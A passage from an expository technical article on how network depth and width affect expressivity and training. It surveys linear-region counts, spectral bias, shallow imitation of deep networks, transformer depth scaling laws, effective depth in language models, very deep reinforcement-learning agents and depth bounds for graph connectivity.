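At a fixed number of neurons, depth has no consistent effect on the number of regions, as Hanin and Rolnick predicted. Residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, had a clearer effect. In the largest pair of networks that Wei and colleagues compared, the one with residual connections had 21,263 regions, compared with 7,026 for the one without.

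Training on a harder task can leave a network with fewer regions. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each on random labels for points in a square. The network started with about 1,151 regions. After 50,000 passes, it had 4,229 regions with 500 points to memorise, 1,925 with 2,000 points, and only 41 with 10,000 points, where it never formed a useful decision boundary. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since the network has only about 2,300 parameters. The optimiser also affects the number of regions. With 5,000 points, the network had 962 regions after 10,000 passes of plain stochastic gradient descent, and 452 after the same number with Adam.

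Another experiment by Qi and colleagues isolates the training problem better. They trained networks with three equal hidden layers on one-variable targets with a known number of linear pieces, and required an error of at most 0.02 everywhere on a fine grid. For a target with four pieces, the smallest network that succeeded had 108 neurons. For 24 or 32 pieces, none succeeded, even with 192 neurons. Yet 12 neurons can compute any four-piece target exactly. Four neurons in the first hidden layer produce the initial slope and the three bends, and the later layers copy their outputs. By the same construction, 96 neurons are enough for 32 pieces.

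The total number of regions also doesn't show where they are. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measured the density of bends near the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases. When they trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images, this density fell late in training, while the network became harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the images. They connect this to earlier work in which trained classifiers became nearly flat around the examples and kept their bends near the class boundaries. They also prove that the density is at most a constant times a power of the size of the weights, so penalising large weights should keep it low.

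### Building the pieces in

If good solutions with many pieces exist but training misses them, one remedy is to allow only weights that produce many pieces. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions*, did this for a network four neurons wide. Each hidden layer applies a tent function with an adjustable peak position between 0 and 1. Wherever the peaks are, L hidden layers produce exactly 2^L pieces.

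The output is a weighted sum of the waves from all the layers, as in Yarotsky's construction for x². In each layer, two neurons compute the tent, one keeps the running total, and one supplies a bias that shrinks from layer to layer. The weights in the sum follow the rule

sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ·(1 − aᵢ₊₁)·aᵢ₊₂,

without which the output could not approach a smooth curve as layers are added. If every peak is at 1/2, each weight is a quarter of the one before, and the result is Yarotsky's parabola. Gradient descent first moves only the peaks. A second phase then trains all the weights freely.

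Milkert and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers on four smooth targets, using 500 evenly spaced points on [0, 1] and 30 runs of each method. The lowest mean squared errors were:

| Target | Standard training | Tent initialisation only | Training the peaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10^−5 | 7.6 × 10^−7 | 7.9 × 10^−8 |
| x^11 | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 1.9 × 10^−5 | 8.9 × 10^−7 |
| quarter period of a sine | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 2.0 × 10^−7 | 5.1 × 10^−8 |
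| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 6.8 × 10^−8 |

The errors fall by factors of about 25 to 890. Comparing the lowest errors is fairest because about half of the standard networks collapsed when every neuron in some layer switched off permanently.

Applying the parabola calculation to x³ gives an L2 error of about 0.0093/p⁴ for p ideally placed pieces. The best standard network therefore did about as well as five ideal pieces, although it had 20 neurons. With the peaks trained first, the network had 32 pieces available and did about as well as 18 or 19 ideal ones.

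For these targets, training was the limiting factor, since a network of the same size could represent the better solutions. Milkert and colleagues explain why gradient descent struggles to add pieces by itself. A neuron whose input never crosses zero contributes no bend, and an infinitesimal change to its weights does not create one, so the gradient carries no information about the missing piece.

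However, the targets are smooth curves and the method supplies the oscillations in advance, so the experiments do not show that training could discover a triangle wave. More pieces also may not help on other tasks. When Milkert and colleagues put their construction into the final layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, the modified network learned faster at first on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but ended with about the same accuracy as the ordinary version.

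### Low frequencies first

A network can have many linear pieces and still barely oscillate, so frequency measures oscillation more directly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network of width 256 on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles on [0, 1]. They tracked how much of each wave the network had learned.

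The network learned the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fast waves made up most of the error. Rahaman and colleagues call this preference spectral bias. They also moved the trained weights in 100 random directions and found that the fast waves were much less robust to these changes than the slow ones.

The same thing happened on MNIST. With mostly high-frequency noise added to the labels, the network matched the true labels after about 200 steps. It then began to fit the noise, and its error on the true labels rose.

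One explanation is that faster waves have steeper slopes. A sine wave of amplitude 1 with 50 cycles per unit of input has slopes of up to 314, compared with 31 for five cycles. The product of the layers' weight norms limits the network's slope, and gradient descent increases those norms only gradually. Rahaman and colleagues saw the norms grow as the network learned the faster waves.

Training a very wide network behaves approximately like a linear system, in which different patterns in the error shrink at different fixed rates. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) works out those rates for a simple depth-2 ReLU network. In that analysis, n steps of size ε resolve frequencies up to about (εn)^(1/4), so doubling the frequency takes 16 times as many steps. By that rule, the wave m^20, which has 524,288 teeth, would need about 8 × 10^22 times as many steps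 as a single tooth.

Real classifiers show the bias too, but the frequencies vary across the input space. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured the frequencies of the functions that image classifiers learned on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, changes that improved test accuracy tended to raise the frequencies overall but lower them near the examples of each class. This fits Patel and Montúfar's picture of a function that is flat around the data and varies elsewhere.

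### Sines instead of ReLUs

Practitioners can work around spectral bias when they need fine detail, for instance to represent an image as a function of pixel position. In 2020, Sitzmann and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a sine. In the same year, Tancik and colleagues used random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht had introduced for kernel machines in 2007. They replaced an ordinary network's input x with the values cos(2π⟨b, x⟩) and sin(2π⟨b, x⟩) for many random frequency vectors b.

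A sine activation removes the separation for the triangle wave. The function

1/2 − (4/π²)·cos(2^n·πx)

needs only one sinusoidal neuron at depth 2, and it captures 98.6% of the variance of m^n. For n = 20, a depth-2 ReLU network needs about 262,000 neurons to capture half. Telgarsky's theorem does not cover sines, because they are not semi-algebraic and can cross 1/2 without limit.

The separations of depth 3 from depth 2 by Eldan and Shamir and by de la Salle still hold for sinusoidal activations, because a sinusoidal neuron is also a ridge function. Fourier features help only if another hidden layer follows them, which makes the network a depth-3 network with an untrained first layer.

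Sines don't fully solve the training problem either. On [0, 1], two cosines with different whole numbers of cycles have zero correlation, so a neuron that starts at the wrong frequency gets little information about the right one. The designer therefore has to choose a suitable range of frequencies beforehand. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), on networks that learn their activation functions, also reports that Fourier-type functions weaken the bias but can make training less stable.

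Another option is to change the loss. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists training methods that also penalise errors in the derivatives. Differentiating a wave with k cycles multiplies its amplitude by 2πk, so this loss puts more weight on fast waves.

### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

If trained deep networks use so little of their capacity to oscillate, a shallow network might be able to compute the same functions. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this on the task of identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in the TIMIT speech recordings. They trained deep networks on the labelled data. They then trained depth-2 networks without the labels, to reproduce the numerical scores that an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks gave each phoneme.

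| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Single convolutional network | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | ensemble's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
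| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | ensemble's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |

With the same number of parameters, the shallow imitator was slightly more accurate than the fully connected deep network. When trained on the labels, the shallow network was less accurate than the deep one, and making it 50 times wider did not help. So a shallow network could represent a function at least this accurate, but training on the labels did not find one.

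The comparison favours the imitators somewhat, because they learned from an ensemble that was better than any single network, while the deep networks learned only from the labels. Neither imitator matched the ensemble, which Ba and Caruana attribute to a lack of unlabelled speech to train the imitators on. They measured accuracy on the task, so an imitator need not be close to the ensemble in L2 error.

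The result is weaker for images. On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana had to add a convolutional layer before the imitator's wide hidden layer, making it a depth-3 network. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) notes that this imitator also needed 30 times as many parameters as its teacher. In the 2016 experiments, networks of different depths were again trained to imitate very accurate models, and they needed several convolutional layers to do well on this kind of task.

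## What depth does in large trained models

Most of the theorems on L2 error separate depth 3 from depth 2, using target functions that oscillate far more than trained networks do. Large language models have dozens of layers, and if the extra layers help, they probably do so for some reason other than representing such functions.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to this vector, and a feedforward network with one hidden layer then adds a function of the result. The running total is called the residual stream, and the number of coordinates in it, m, is the model's width. Since one layer contains several nonlinear steps, papers on transformers count layers rather than depth in the earlier sense.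 A model with ℓ layers has about 12m²ℓ parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. A model with four times as many layers must therefore be half as wide to have the same number of parameters.

### Width against depth at equal size

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many shapes and found that a wide range of shapes performed almost equally well. The best width was about 100 times the number of layers, and many later models kept that ratio.

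*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison put deep models at a disadvantage. The best learning rate and initial weights change with the number of layers, so settings that suit a shallow model can be poor for a deep one. CompleteP, the method the paper proposes, divides what each layer adds to the residual stream by a number proportional to the number of layers and adjusts the optimiser's settings to match. With this method, settings tuned on a 2-layer model stayed close to optimal up to 128 layers.

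Earlier work had often divided by √ℓ instead. A toy layer that adds w₂w₁h/ℓ^α to a single number h shows the difference. For each layer to contribute about 1/ℓ of the change in the output, training must move both weights by about ℓ^(α−1). The product of these two movements adds a nonlinear term about ℓ^(α−1) times the size of the linear part. With α = 1/2 and 100 layers, the nonlinear term is about a tenth of the linear part, so each layer behaves almost linearly in its weights. With α = 1, the nonlinear term does not shrink relative to the linear part as layers are added.

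Dey and colleagues then compared shapes at about 1.5 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token:

| Training rule | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for width only | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 |

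CompleteP cuts the deep model's disadvantage from 0.084 to 0.044. CompleteP and the older rule allow exactly the same functions, because a layer's last weight matrix can absorb the division by ℓ, so the improvement comes entirely from optimisation. CompleteP also widens the range of good shapes. A width of only 12 times the number of layers stays within 1% of the best loss, compared with about 39 times under the older rule. The best model still has 32 layers rather than 179.

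Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, conclude more strongly that transformers should be wider, not deeper. Near 7 billion parameters, their 32-layer model reached a loss of 2.298, while a narrower 64-layer model reached 2.417. But they used only one random seed, and they kept the same peak learning rate at every depth, the problem that Dey and colleagues identified. The deeper model was also slightly smaller, with about 6.4 billion parameters to the other's 6.9 billion by the paper's formula.

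In another of their comparisons, at width 512, a model with 24 layers had a loss of 3.468, against 3.435 for one with 16. The larger model would compute exactly the same function as the smaller one if its eight extra layers added zero, so its higher loss must come from training or from chance.

The best shape also depends on the task. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) arranged 100,000 parameters in five ways, from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40, and found similar loss and accuracy in all five. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) found a clear advantage for depth in networks that plan delivery routes. A model with 42 layers of width 128 and 9 million parameters beat models with 6 and 12 layers of width 512, which had 21 million and 41.5 million parameters. Doubling the parameters by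 adding layers roughly halved the remaining gap in solution quality, while doubling them by widening the layers reduced it by only 15 to 24%.

### Averaging instead of composition

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how quickly extra layers reduce the loss. They fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained in 2022, with the formula

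loss = L₀ + a/m^0.98 + b/ℓ^1.2 + c/D^0.30,

where D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent for depth is uncertain by 0.3, so it is compatible with 1. Doubling the number of layers then halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) calculates that if both model exponents are exactly 1, the best width-to-depth ratio for a fixed number of parameters is m/ℓ = a/(2b). An eightfold increase in parameters then doubles both the width and the number of layers, and halves the loss term for each. This constant ratio conflicts with Dey and colleagues' finding that the best ratio increases with model size. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory could not justify keeping the ratio fixed.

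Liu and colleagues attribute the 1/ℓ law to averaging. If each of ℓ layers makes a similar small correction with an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors partly cancel, leaving a total of about √ℓ·(1/ℓ) = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth path in small steps, each step's error would be about 1/ℓ² and the loss would fall like 1/ℓ³. Both laws appeared under the expected conditions in experiments that trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one.

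The internal behaviour of real models fits the averaging account better. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the middle layers turned the vectors of 99.6% of tokens by similar small angles, and the changes made by successive layers were almost unrelated. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vectors less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

This does not rule out composition altogether. Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". They disrupted the landmark's name, then restored the vectors one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. An early group of layers retrieved facts about the landmark, and a later group extracted the city. A model can therefore carry out a few dependent steps, each spread over many similar layers. The fit also averages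 over all text, so it could easily miss a benefit confined to a small share of difficult tokens.

### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this more directly, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model. They removed one layer at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Removing a layer from the first half changed them a great deal, while removing one from the second half had much less effect, and almost none on the processing of later tokens. The late layers still mattered for the current prediction, but they mostly refined it independently of one another rather than computing intermediate results for further use.

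Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use more of their layers on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average position of the influential layers, for questions that chain several facts and for mathematics problems of varying difficulty. The score did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty. They also fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of the 14B version, which has 48. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers.

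The samples were small, with ten problems for most of the Llama measurements and 20 per level for the depth score. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found much the same across Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By one measure, the transition from building features to refining them came about 60 to 75% of the way through nearly every model, whether the task was everyday text or competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One measure put the transition at layer 1 for one model and at layer 22 for two closely related models on the same problems.

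Results on a more controlled task are partly different. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about a family and asked how two members were related. The models had to combine 2 to 10 stated relationships to find the answer, which was always a single token. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. After further training on the task, the models adjusted their use of layers more consistently.

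The choice of measurement probably explains some of the disagreement, since the same model can look shallow on one test and deep on another. Csordás and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, most of which may be easy to predict, while Curth and colleagues looked at the one token that requires the whole chain. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that early layers matter most when the test measures the likelihood of text or the retrieval of facts, while middle and late layers are essential for reasoning and for generating answers.

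The training data matters too. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did reach later layers. So the architecture permits composition, even if ordinary pretraining produces little of it.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and observing the results, usually with networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used up to 1,024. Their simulated robots had to reach goals without demonstrations. One network learned which actions lead towards which future states, and another learned to choose actions accordingly. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal:

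| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and the behaviour changed with it. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers it learned to vault over the maze wall.

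The 64-layer networks also have more parameters, but size alone does not explain the gains. Wang and colleagues compared depth with width in three tasks, and in all three, networks with 8 layers of width 256 beat networks with 4 layers of width 2,048, despite having far fewer parameters.

A better agent also explores more and so collects better data. To separate this effect from the network's own ability to learn, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helps both in collecting data and in learning from it, and each benefit depends on the other.

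Wang and colleagues attribute the deep learner's advantage to expressivity, but their experiment, which holds the data fixed, does not show whether the shallow network was unable to represent a good policy or training merely failed to find one. Other results suggest that training matters a lot. Three standard algorithms of another type did not improve beyond 4 layers. When the networks were trained on a fixed set of recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance drastically worse on two of three tasks. The gains also depended on residual connections and on layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

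### Tasks with many dependent steps

Theorems about exact answers to problems whose steps depend on one another fit the reasoning tasks better than theorems about L2 approximation of waves. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies graph connectivity. Given n points and a list of one-way links, the task is to decide whether a path leads from point s to point t.

Following the path one link at a time could take n − 1 steps, but doubling is much faster. Suppose the model knows every pair of points joined by a path of at most 4 links. A path of at most 8 links from i to j exists exactly when some midpoint k has a path of at most 4 links from i and another to j. Checking all midpoints in parallel takes two transformer layers, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds are enough. With the layers that set up the calculation and read off the answer, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer needs

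18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

Thirty-two layers are therefore enough for 128 points. For n points, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. By the formula, 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but the construction would then need about 10^28 blank tokens.

Under the corresponding lower bound, no fixed number of layers works for every n, even if the width grows polynomially. Constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can simulate such a transformer, and most complexity theorists believe that these circuits cannot solve connectivity. Nobody has proved this, so unlike Eldan and Shamir's theorem, the bound is conditional. It implies only that the number of layers must eventually grow with n, so 128 points might need fewer than 32 layers.

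Merrill and Sabharwal tested a related task by training. The input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and the model must give their combined effect after each one. Neighbouring rearrangements can be combined in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, so the required depth should again grow like log₂ n. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the longest sequence n that a trained model handled with at least 95% accuracy followed

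layers = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8.

Each doubling of the length took about five more layers. With 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, doubling the width added only about seven items. By the two fits, a 24-layer model has a limit of about 310 items, and a 6-layer model would need a width of around 10^15 to match it. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested, but it illustrates the exponential growth in width that the theory predicts.

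### More steps from the same layers

A fixed number of layers limits the computation behind each token, but a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. In the task with five objects, it can write down the combined arrangement after each item and use it for the next, so each step needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens applies 32,000 layers in total, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones.

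Writing out intermediate reasoning, known as chain of thought, adds sequential computation. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained to reason at length and found that the reasoning versions made no greater use of their layers per token. They attribute the better reasoning to the longer text these versions write.

Generated text carries little information back to the first layer, since only the chosen token returns. It also takes many steps to make up for missing depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for an input of length n, writing about log n tokens does not take a transformer beyond what constant-depth threshold circuits can compute, while adding about log n layers is enough to solve graph connectivity.

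A looped transformer gets its extra steps by applying the same layers repeatedly. The network for connectivity stores 20 layers and, for n points, runs two of them ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. It therefore runs 32 layers for 128 points and 38 for 1,024, with no additional weights. For this reason, *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that comparisons with looped models separately state the number of stored parameters, the amount of training and the computation per answer.

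### Telling representation from optimisation

Depth may help because shallow networks of feasible size cannot represent the solution, or because training finds it more easily in deep networks. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment can keep the task fixed and change only how the shallow network is trained. If the shallow network matches the deep one after training on the deep network's outputs, or after starting from better weights, then depth helped by making the solution easier to find. For example, Ba and Caruana's shallow networks matched deep speech-recognition networks after training on their outputs.

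Failure is harder to interpret, because the new training method might also have missed a good solution. If depth helps with representation, the width a shallow network needs should grow rapidly with the difficulty of the task, whatever the training method, and ideally a lower bound would explain why. The rearrangement task comes closest to this pattern, although its lower bound is conditional and Merrill and Sabharwal used only one training procedure. The humanoid case could be tested by training wide 4-layer networks to copy the actions of the 256-layer agent. If they learned to vault the wall, depth would have been needed to discover the behaviour but not to represent it.

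Residual connections make it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers, because a new layer can start by changing almost nothing. They do not explain why those layers should beat a wider network. A more specific reason is that later layers can reuse features from earlier ones. Once early layers have retrieved facts about the Space Needle, later layers can use them to answer many different questions without computing them again. Reuse affects both what the network can represent and how easily it can be trained, as in the theorems on hierarchical targets, where learning each level gives training a starting point for the next.

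Hardware mostly favours wide networks. Graphics processors can compute all the neurons in a layer at once but must finish one layer before starting the next, and in the experiments with 100,000 parameters the wide, shallow transformers trained and ran much faster. Narrow, deep models suit devices with little memory because these can load one layer at a time. These constraints affect which shapes engineers choose, but they cannot explain why a deeper network reaches a lower loss with the same number of parameters.
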